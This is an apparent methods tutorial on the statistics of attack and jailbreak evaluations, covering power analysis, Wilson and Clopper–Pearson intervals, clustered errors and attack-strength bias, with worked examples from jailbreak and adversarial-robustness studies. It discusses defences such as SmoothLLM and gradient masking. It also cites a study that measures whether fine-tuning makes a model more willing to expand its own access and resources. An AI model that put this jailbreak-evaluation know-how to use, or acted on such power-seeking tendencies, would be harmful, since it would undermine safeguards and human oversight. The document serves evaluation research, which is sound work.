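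For a test with 198 questions and the same variances, Miller calculates that going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further answers help little, since even an unlimited number would leave it at 6.6 points because of the error from the choice of questions. An experimenter with a fixed budget should therefore add answers while randomness in the answers causes most of the error, and after that write more questions.

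The variances in those examples are invented, though plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured actual variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. This is true, for example, of two models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

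| Comparison on HumanEval | Difference needed for $p < 0.05$ |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis of each model | 11 points |
| Separate analysis, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired analysis | 8 points |
| Paired analysis, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

These are thresholds for a significant result, not minimum detectable effects. If the true difference equals the threshold, the result is significant only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold, or nearly 16 points in the first row.

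Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference is about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's success rate. For a five-point difference near 50%, this gives a required sample of about 785 questions, close to the table row above with 25% discordant pairs. The rule comes from capability tests, so it is only a starting point for attacks. The outcomes of two jailbreaks that exploit different weaknesses could differ more often than those of two similar models.

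### Power in published experiments

Low power is an old problem in language research. Card and colleagues estimated how large an improvement over the best model each test in GLUE, then a standard group of language tests, could detect. On MRPC, which has 1,725 pairs of sentences, the minimum detectable effect was 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a new record had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.63 points. The other two tests with fewer than 2,000 items had the same problem. Only 46% of the improvements they collected would have had adequate power.

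They add that a significant result from a small experiment tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the attacks with success rates of 50% and 55% and 15% discordant images are tested on only 100 images. Power is then about 25%, and the observed gap must reach about 7.6 points to be significant. The significant results average nearly 10 points, about twice the true difference, so a reader who sees only published significant results would greatly overestimate the better attack's advantage.

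Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* disputes the related belief that a significant result from a low-powered test is probably a fluke. It finds little theoretical support for this belief in either of the main schools of statistics. The objection has some merit, because a valid 5% test has the same false positive rate at any sample size. But significant results from low-powered tests still tend to exaggerate the effect, because they are selected for being large.

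Effects are harder to detect in jailbreak tests when harmful answers are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used safety tests to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, two popular sets of harmful requests. Reaching 80% power would require 4,670 prompts per model with a two-sided test or 3,679 with a one-sided test.

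The published power figures are consistent with a one-sided test. With a two-sided test, 2,100 prompts give a power of about 47% instead of 59%. Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions and that the tests measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the eight tests have enough power to detect a halving of that rate, so the conclusion applies to rare harms, not to safety tests in general.

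The requirement of 4,670 also assumes that each model answers its own set of prompts, but developers usually give both models the same ones. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails, their results differ on 0.5% of prompts, always in the safer model's favor, and about 1,580 prompts are enough. If the two models never fail on the same prompt, pairing doesn't reduce the requirement, which is about 4,700. Clustering increases the requirement. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from one template, and models tend to respond similarly to prompts in the same group. Kaur accounts for this by multiplying the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is their correlation. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 4,670 to almost 8,900.

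Simulation is the practical method when an experiment is too complicated for any of these formulas. The experimenter chooses a sample size and an assumed effect, generates artificial data, runs the planned test, and repeats this many times. Power is the share of runs with a significant result in the right direction. Pfründer and colleagues used simulation to plan their study of rewritten statements, in which several attackers worked on each statement. They wanted to know whether people's advantage over the language model depends on the direction of the attack (truth to lie or lie to truth).

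They took the effect and the variances from a pilot with 386 attack sequences, each consisting of up to ten attempts on one statement, and simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size. Power was 76% with 304 sequences, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608. Because the pilot might have exaggerated the effect, they repeated the simulations with three-quarters, half and a quarter of it. With three-quarters of the effect, 608 sequences still gave 80% power. With half, it took 1,216 sequences to reach 80% power, and with a quarter, none of the sample sizes they tried reached it.

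They then collected 660 sequences, expecting to lose about 10%. They lost 24% and kept 501, mainly because some statements rewritten by people had strayed from the original meaning and some rewritten by the model were too short. Simulated power was still above 90% for the effect seen in the pilot, but they had planned with a 5% threshold and then used a 1% threshold for the reported tests, which lowers the power. The effect was very large. People disguised 52.2% of truths and 52.7% of lies, while the language model disguised 4.2% of truths and 90.6% of lies. The plan is worth copying, especially its allowance for the pilot having overestimated the effect, but the target sample size should include a generous reserve for unexpected losses.

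The power analysis in *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) contains a mistake. The paper measures how often AI agents that operate a computer leak private information during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. For 117 scenarios per agent, it gives a minimum detectable $h$ of 0.259 and describes this as the value for a test of two proportions. But 0.259 is $2.80/\sqrt{117}$, which applies when comparing one measured rate with a fixed number. For two separate groups of 117, the value is $2.80\sqrt{2/117}$, or 0.366. Starting from a leak rate of 65%, the smallest detectable rise is then about 16 points instead of the published 11.7.

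The agents all faced the same scenarios, so a paired calculation would have been better than either, and its result would depend on the discordant pairs. The mistake doesn't affect the main findings, because the best and worst agents differ by 84 points. It matters more for a smaller follow-up in which one agent's leak rate rose from 14% to 43%. Goel and Gurevych report a retrospective power of 99.7% for this comparison, which matches the one-sample formula with 50 runs. But the 43% comes from only 14 runs in which the agent got far enough to count. With 14 runs in one group and about 115 in the other, the same method gives a power of roughly 65%. Goel and Gurevych do caution readers that these groups are small.

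### Showing that two results are about the same

Sometimes an experimenter wants to show that there is no meaningful difference, for example that a defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy or that altered images look as natural as the originals. A non-significant result can't establish either claim. The experimenter needs an *equivalence test*, which requires first choosing the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

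Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, use one to check whether people notice the changes made by attacks that recolour or redraw an image. Participants rated real and altered images on a five-point scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers treat the two kinds as equivalent if their mean ratings differ by less than 0.2 points. The procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above +0.2 and one to rule out a difference below −0.2, and both must be significant. With 346 participants in total, none of the six attacks passed. (The 0.2 is in rating points and has nothing to do with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.2.)

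The meaning of such a test depends on its bounds. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of participants from their first three experiments and measured how much the mean rating of real images varied. They set the bounds at ±0.2 based on the largest range they observed, and the same simulations suggested that 50 participants per attack were enough for stable means. These bounds therefore measure noise in the ratings. Bounds based on how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious would be easier to defend, but finding them would take a separate study.

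The same method works for attack success rates. If two attacks are truly equal, the number of images needed to show that they differ by less than $\Delta$ is about

$$n=(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2\,\frac{\psi}{\Delta^2},$$

where the squared sum is 8.56 for two one-sided 5% tests and 80% power. With 15% discordant images, showing equivalence within five points takes about 514 images, slightly more than detecting a five-point difference. Showing it within two points takes about 3,200.

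## Confidence intervals for success rates

The simplest confidence interval for a success rate extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of it. Miller recommends this interval for language model tests and justifies it by the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the interval for tests with thousands of items but advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Many attack experiments are that small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used 50 requests per model, and Chu et al. used 160.

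### Four intervals for one rate

Suppose that $k$ of $n$ independent trials succeed, so the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and let $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The *normal interval* is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wald interval calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which makes it unreliable in small samples. If the observed rate happens to be closer to 0 or 1 than the true rate is, the standard error will be too small.

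The *Wilson interval* avoids this by checking each candidate value $p$ with the standard error that would apply if $p$ were the true rate. It keeps every value that satisfies $(\hat p-p)^2 \le z^2\,p(1-p)/n$. Solving this for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 0.5 than $\hat p$ is, and both ends always lie between 0 and 1.

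The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

With no successes the lower end is 0, and with no failures the upper end is 1.

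The *Beta posterior interval* comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before the experiment. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ successes, the updated distribution is

$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k),$$

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

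*Coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true rate. The normal interval's coverage approaches 95% only as the sample grows. The Wilson interval is also approximate, but its coverage gets close to 95% with much smaller samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for every true rate and sample size, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. For someone who accepts the prior, the Beta interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, which is how many people misread an ordinary confidence interval.

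| Method | 380 of 760 | 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46.4% to 53.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 46.5% to 53.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 46.4% to 53.6% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 46.5% to 53.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

The choice of method makes no practical difference for the running example's 380 successes among 760 images, and little difference for somewhat smaller tests if the rate is moderate. For a model that solves 137 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. But for 0 successes in 50, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the experiment proved the attack never works.

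### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 artificial datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. For every dataset, they computed intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds.

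With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller datasets. The *bootstrap*, which draws new datasets at random from the original one and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates, also gave intervals that contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals had close to the right coverage at all four dataset sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

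This test favored the Beta interval because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried distributions in which models mostly do well or mostly do badly, and the Beta intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal ones.

The normal interval's 92.5% coverage, against the intended 95%, is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, and coverage is much lower near the ends of that range. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage for any particular rate. These are the figures for 50 trials.

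| Method | Coverage at a true rate of 50% | Coverage at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 64% |
| Wilson | 94% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97% | 98% |
| Beta posterior | 94% | 92% |

At a true rate of 2%, the chance of seeing no successes in 50 trials is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, and the normal interval then shrinks to the single point zero, which excludes the true rate. Low rates are common in attack experiments, since developers of a defence hope for them. At 2%, the Wilson and Beta intervals also contain the true rate slightly less often than their stated confidence level, so someone who needs guaranteed coverage, perhaps to certify that a system is safe enough, should use Clopper–Pearson.

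Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give a sample size above which the normal interval becomes safe, because that depends on the true rate, which nobody knows beforehand. They argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. This is convincing for a single rate, and the Wilson interval is a good default. Miller's approach is more useful when trials come in groups or when scores can take values between 0 and 1, which the Wilson formula doesn't allow.

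### When no attack succeeds

With no successes ($k = 0$), the Wilson condition reduces to $p \le z^2(1-p)/n$, so the upper end of the interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 50 trials at 95% confidence, this is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%. The Clopper–Pearson condition becomes $(1-p_U)^{50}=0.025$, which also gives 7.1%.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for an upper bound on the rate. It asks which rate would produce no successes in $n$ trials with a probability of 5%:

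$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50 trials the rule gives 6%, and the exact value is 5.8%. This one-sided bound is lower than 7.1% because it places the whole 5% risk of error above the upper limit, whereas a two-sided interval places only 2.5% there. Both are valid, but a paper should state which one it uses, and an experimenter who planned to report two-sided intervals should not switch after seeing no successes. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials with no successes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

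In the earlier result for Llama 2, none of 50 unaltered requests succeeded on one attempt, but half succeeded within 100 attempts. The true single-attempt rate was therefore above zero, which is consistent with the interval from 0% to 7.1% but not with the normal interval.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report several zeros of this kind in *Breaking the Assumptions*, which audits six jailbreak defences on six open-weight models, using 100 jailbreak prompts that read like ordinary language. They chose the Wilson interval because several of their rates are near 0 or 1, but their tables of success rates, which contain most of the zeros, have no intervals. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, and the paper calls one of them, DeepSeek-r1, "perfectly resistant" to single-message attacks. The Wilson interval for 0 of 100 extends to 3.7%.

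A filter that flags prompts with unusual wording also flagged none of 3,000 records. The rule of three would put its detection rate below 0.1% if the records were independent, but they come from only 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five filter settings. Applying the rule to the 100 prompts gives a more realistic bound of 3% for new prompts of the same kind.

The Clopper–Pearson interval also applies when every trial gives the same positive result. Some defences make several altered copies of a prompt, judge each copy and take a majority vote. They offer a formal guarantee only if the lower bound on the probability of the winning verdict is above 50%. When all $N$ copies agree, the lower bound of the two-sided 95% interval is $0.025^{1/N}$. This is 48% for five copies and 54% for six, so a guarantee at this confidence level requires at least six copies.

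### A separate interval for each denominator

The conditional success rate and robust accuracy come from the same experiment, but each needs its own interval because the first is calculated from 760 images and the second from 1,000. The running example has these Wilson intervals.

| Rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 760 of 1,000 | 73.3% to 78.5% |
| Conditional success rate | 380 of 760 | 46.5% to 53.5% |
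| Robust accuracy | 380 of 1,000 | 35.0% to 41.0% |
| Error under attack | 620 of 1,000 | 59.0% to 65.0% |

Only the last two are interchangeable, since each is 100% minus the other. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the conditional success rate, but this identity does not correctly convert the interval for one rate into the interval for the other. Applying it to the ends of the conditional interval, with clean accuracy fixed at 76%, gives a robust accuracy of 35.3% to 40.7%. This is too narrow because a different 1,000 images would have given a different clean accuracy. Converting in the other direction gives a conditional interval of 46.0% to 53.9%, which is too wide because the calculation attributes all the variation in robust accuracy to the attack.

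For a rate $A$ of clean accuracy, $S$ of conditional success and $R$ of robust accuracy, the variances combine approximately as

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{R^2}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{A^2}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{(1-S)^2}.$$

In the example, clean accuracy contributes about a fifth of the total on the left. Computing each interval from its own count avoids the problem. A single error bar can't apply to a whole table of models, because the margin depends on how many images each model classifies correctly. If another classifier gets only 500 of the 1,000 images right and the attack again succeeds on half of them, the margin on its conditional rate is about 4.4 points instead of 3.5.

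### What counts as one trial

All four intervals assume independent trials. Jailbreak experiments often break this assumption because they test each request several times, perhaps with different random seeds or in different *templates* (fixed wordings into which the experimenter inserts the request). The responses to one request form a *cluster*. If a model refuses a request in one template, it will probably refuse it in others, so another response to the same request adds less information than a response to a new one.

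Suppose an experimenter sends 50 requests in ten templates each, and the model answers 25 of the requests in every template and the other 25 in none. The 500 responses include 250 successes, but only 50 of the outcomes are independent, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/50}$, or 7.1 percentage points. Treating the responses as 500 independent trials would give 2.2 points. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as though they were separate questions.

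Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score of response $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ the average of all $n$ scores and $\text{SE}$ the ordinary standard error. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}.$$

The triple sum runs over pairs of responses in the same cluster. When two responses are both above or both below the average, the product of their deviations is positive and the standard error grows. If responses within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. In the example where each request always has the same outcome, the formula gives a standard error of 7.1 points.

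Miller computed both versions on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP has several questions about each passage of text, as does RACE-H, which is drawn from school exams. MGSM contains each mathematics problem translated into ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
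| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones, since precision depends on the square root of the sample size. The correction makes little difference for RACE-H. Ratios for jailbreak templates may differ from both, so experimenters have to calculate the correction from their own data.

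Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered standard error also fails on small datasets. In their simulation, each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\big).$$

The parameter $d$ controls how similar the clusters are, and the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster is $1/(1+d)$. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage with little data. One reason is that if every response is a refusal, every deviation from the average is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too. With few clusters, the clustered standard error also depends on only a few products and is very noisy.

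Their simulation is a demanding test, since half of the datasets have a within-cluster correlation above about 0.6. Miller's ratios imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The warning still applies to many attack experiments, because 50 requests are only 50 clusters, however many responses each request has.

Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly worked at every size in the simulation. It draws thousands of pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from a prior, weights each pair by the probability of the observed success counts under that pair, resamples the pairs according to their weights, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled $\theta$ values as the interval. This takes very little compute compared with running the model.

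An experimenter can also make the request the unit of analysis. A best-of-$k$ rate already does this. Each request either had at least one success or did not, so a Wilson interval works, with $n$ equal to the number of requests. Averaging over attempts instead gives each request a score such as 0.3. The Wilson formula does not apply to these scores, but with enough requests, an experimenter can use the ordinary standard error of their mean.

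Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, which keeps clusters intact. The study tests whether fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to expand its own access and resources. It measures that trait with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A *design effect* measures how much the correlation among paraphrases widens the intervals compared with treating every reply as independent. Across six comparisons, it rose steadily with the size of the shift, from 0.9 where fine-tuning had moved the result by about one point to 3.0 where it had moved it by 43 points. Correlation measured in a pilot with a weak attack could therefore be a poor guide to an experiment with a strong one.

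Clustering also affects Pratap and colleagues' interval for one of their defences. The defence deletes part of a prompt and checks what remains, and they tested three deletion lengths. In 283 records every shortened version was still unsafe, and the defence missed a successful jailbreak in 91 of them. They report this as 32.2%, with a Wilson interval of 27.0% to 37.8%. The arithmetic is right, but the records include the same prompts at all three lengths, and the overall success rate was identical at each length. If the three results for a prompt always agreed, there would be only about 94 independent cases, and the interval would be roughly 23% to 42%. Even this wider interval does not account for the six models receiving the same prompts.

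### Templates and judges as samples

Testing more requests reduces only some kinds of error. If an experiment uses one template and one judge, a thousand requests will measure the success rate for that template and judge very precisely, but the result may not hold for other reasonable templates or judges.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats these choices as further samples. With $n$ items, $V$ prompt wordings and $J$ judges, and leaving out interactions between them, the variance of the average is roughly

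$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_V}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_J}{J},$$

where $\sigma^2_V$ and $\sigma^2_J$ measure how much the result changes from one wording or judge to another. Only the first term shrinks as items accumulate. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored the other sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the correct error bars were about two to three times as long. (These figures are from the November 2026 version of the paper. Kaplan cites it for a range of 40% to 60%.)

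Messing demonstrated the effect on 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers. Three judge models each scored every contest with five prompt wordings, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. A 95% interval from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 contests. With 2,000 contests, coverage fell to 78% because the interval had narrowed around that combination's result rather than the average.

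The problem is smaller when the scoring doesn't depend on a judge. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, intervals that ignored prompt wording had 91% and 93% coverage at the two smallest budgets Messing tried. The experimenter has to estimate the size of the correction from a pilot that varies the wordings and judges.

Some benchmarks count only the variation between repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks. Messing notes that these intervals are even narrower than the usual ones. OpenAI, which resamples attempts on each problem, acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". For jailbreaks, such an interval would show how much the success rate on the same 50 requests might change if someone reran the experiment. That is a legitimate quantity to estimate, but the interval narrows towards zero width with more runs and can't support a claim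 about other harmful requests.

### The difference between two attacks

The right way to compare two attacks is to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their success rates. Readers often check whether the attacks' separate intervals overlap instead. Suppose that an old attack succeeds on 380 of the 760 images the model initially classified correctly, and a new one succeeds on 418 of the same 760. The Wilson intervals are 46.5% to 53.5% and 51.4% to 58.5%, which overlap, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the attacks are equally good.

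For two separate groups of images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$. When both attacks run on the same $n$ images, let $c$ be the number that only the new attack turns and $b$ the number that only the old one turns. The interval is then

$$\frac{c-b}{n}\pm z\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}.$$

If $c$ is 76 and $b$ is 38, the difference is 5 points with an interval from 2.3 to 7.7, so the new attack is better despite the overlap. Treating the two results as coming from separate groups would give an interval from almost exactly 0 to 10 points, which would not settle whether the new attack is better.

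Overlap is too strict a test even without pairing. If both rates have a standard error of $s$, their 95% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds $2\times1.96\,s$, or $3.92\,s$. The difference becomes significant at $1.96\sqrt2\,s$, or $2.77\,s$. Anything between these values is significant although the intervals overlap. (Intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference, at least for independent groups of images or prompts.)

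Miller recommends that papers publish the correlation between two models' scores on individual items, because readers can then calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

In the example $r$ is about 0.70, and the formula reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.6 points to 1.4.

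In small samples, normal intervals for differences have the same weakness as those for single rates. Bowyer and colleagues found coverage far below the stated level for both separate and paired comparisons. For separate groups, they mention Newcombe's hybrid interval as a better option but consider it harder to implement. It needs only the ends of the two Wilson intervals, though. If these are $l_1$ to $u_1$ and $l_2$ to $u_2$, the interval for $p_1-p_2$ runs from

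$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat p_1-\hat p_2+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}.$$

One of the main findings of Pratap and colleagues is that SmoothLLM, a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, raised the attack success rate against the model Phi-4 from 24 to 38 of 100 prompts. The Wilson intervals for the two rates overlap (16.7% to 33.2% and 29.1% to 47.8%), but Pratap and colleagues found a significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.03. Newcombe's interval for the increase is 1.2 to 26.2 percentage points. With a separate Beta posterior for each rate, the probability that the defence made Phi-4 easier to attack is about 98%.

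Their test treats the prompts as two separate sets of 100, but both conditions used the same 100 prompts. The width of the paired interval depends on how many prompts changed outcome. With 20 changes, the interval would be 5.7 to 22.3 points, and with 60 it would be about −1 to 29. The evidence is also weaker than a p-value of 0.03 suggests, because this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% threshold by 30, which would require a p-value below 0.0017. The fall from 56% to 28% for another model, Granite, under a different defence has a p-value well below that.

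If the interval for a difference includes zero, that doesn't show equality either. The ends of the interval show how large a difference remains plausible in each direction. Kaplan uses 90% intervals, which correspond to the two one-sided tests used to test equivalence. Fine-tuning one model on data that was three-quarters harmful changed its measured behaviour by −1.2 points compared with fine-tuning on correct advice (interval −2.9 to +0.9). Fine-tuning another model on correct advice changed its behaviour by −2.2 points compared with the original (interval −8.6 to +4.2). Neither change is significant, but only the first result rules out a change of more than 5 points in either direction. Kaplan chose the 5-point limit after the experiments, so it is a convenient reference point and not a proper test.

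## The view that validity and attack strength matter more than sampling error

A confidence interval does not account for an attack that is too weak or a judge that mislabels responses, and a larger sample fixes neither problem. On this view, sample sizes and interval formulas address the smaller part of the error.

### Attack strength as a source of bias

Suppose that a better attack would make the model misclassify 500 of the 760 correctly classified images in the running example, instead of 380. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then at most 26%, but the experimenter reports 38%, with an interval from 35% to 41%. Testing 10,000 images with the same attack would narrow the interval to about 37% to 39% but would not correct the overestimate.

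*Bias* is the difference between the average result of a procedure and the true value. The mean squared error combines it with sampling error:

$$\text{MSE}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Here the bias is 12 points and the standard error is 1.5 points, so the root mean squared error is 12.1 points. Testing ten times as many images would reduce it to 12.0 points.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defender has to show that no attack works. One of the quantities they use to define it is the expected worst-case loss,

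$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The outer average runs over inputs, and a few hundred or a few thousand random ones estimate it well. The inner maximum runs over all the allowed versions of a single input, and an attack that searches them badly will do so however many images the experimenter tests.

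Random testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

Some defences make attacks fail without making the model robust. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. A defence can make the gradient misleading near the test images (*gradient masking*), so that the attack fails even though successful perturbations exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend designing attacks for the specific defence, and they consider tests with attacks that ignore it to be of very limited use. One sign of masking is that an attack without access to gradients succeeds on images where a gradient-based attack fails.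 Another is an attack success rate that stays below 100% even when the perturbation size is unlimited.

An experimenter who runs several attacks can reduce the bias by combining their results image by image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack succeeds on 380 correctly classified images, another succeeds on 350, and both succeed on 300 of the same images, then at least one attack succeeds on 430 and robust accuracy is 33%. Reporting only the better attack would give 38%.

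### The same attack in different software

An attack can be strong in one software library and weak in another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and some of them on four ImageNet classifiers. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image.

They score an attack by its *optimality*. For each attack they plot accuracy against perturbation size and measure the area under the curve. (A small area means that the attack needs only small perturbations.) They also construct a "best known" attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. If $A$ is the area for the attack, $A^*$ the area for the best known attack, $\rho$ the clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ the perturbation size at which the best known attack brings accuracy to zero,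 then

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A^*}.$$

With a clean accuracy of 80% and $\epsilon_0=10$, the product $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ is 8. If the best known area is 2, an attack with an area of 5 has an optimality of $(8-5)/(8-2)=3/6$, or 50%.

Using an attack's original code does not guarantee a strong attack. APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all changes, the original APGD code had an average optimality of 90.9%, compared with 26% for the version in the ART library. On ImageNet, with the usual limit on each pixel, the original code had 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library.

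These figures are not success rates. With no limit on the perturbation, the weak ART version still succeeded on 98.8% of images, but it needed much larger perturbations than necessary. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of once, which uses up the passes before the attack has tried smaller perturbations. An experimenter with a single fixed perturbation budget and no cap on computation might not notice a difference. The ImageNet gap is more worrying because the two versions maximise different loss functions by default, which would probably affect an ordinary experiment too.

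Some implementations were broken. One library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the perturbation, when a working attack should reach 100%.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) find three recurring flaws in robustness tests: inconsistent models and metrics, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. They warn that a weak test can give a false sense of security. They also say that an attack's success rate is highly sensitive to the perturbation budget, so an experimenter can make a model look more robust by choosing a smaller budget.

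A weak attack overstates a model's robustness at the stated perturbation budget. Using a smaller budget makes the test easier, but the result is still correct for that budget and becomes misleading when someone compares it with a result for a larger one.

### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues make this distinction for language models. They argue that two success rates support a conclusion about safety or attack strength if they meet two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the estimands are worth comparing. The earlier comparison between the best of 392 responses and a single response fails this condition, and testing more requests would not fix it. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

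They define an experiment's estimand by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do. In practice, the experimenter replaces the criterion with a judge and the distribution with a finite list of requests. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which requests were drawn, and only if the list is a random sample from the distribution.

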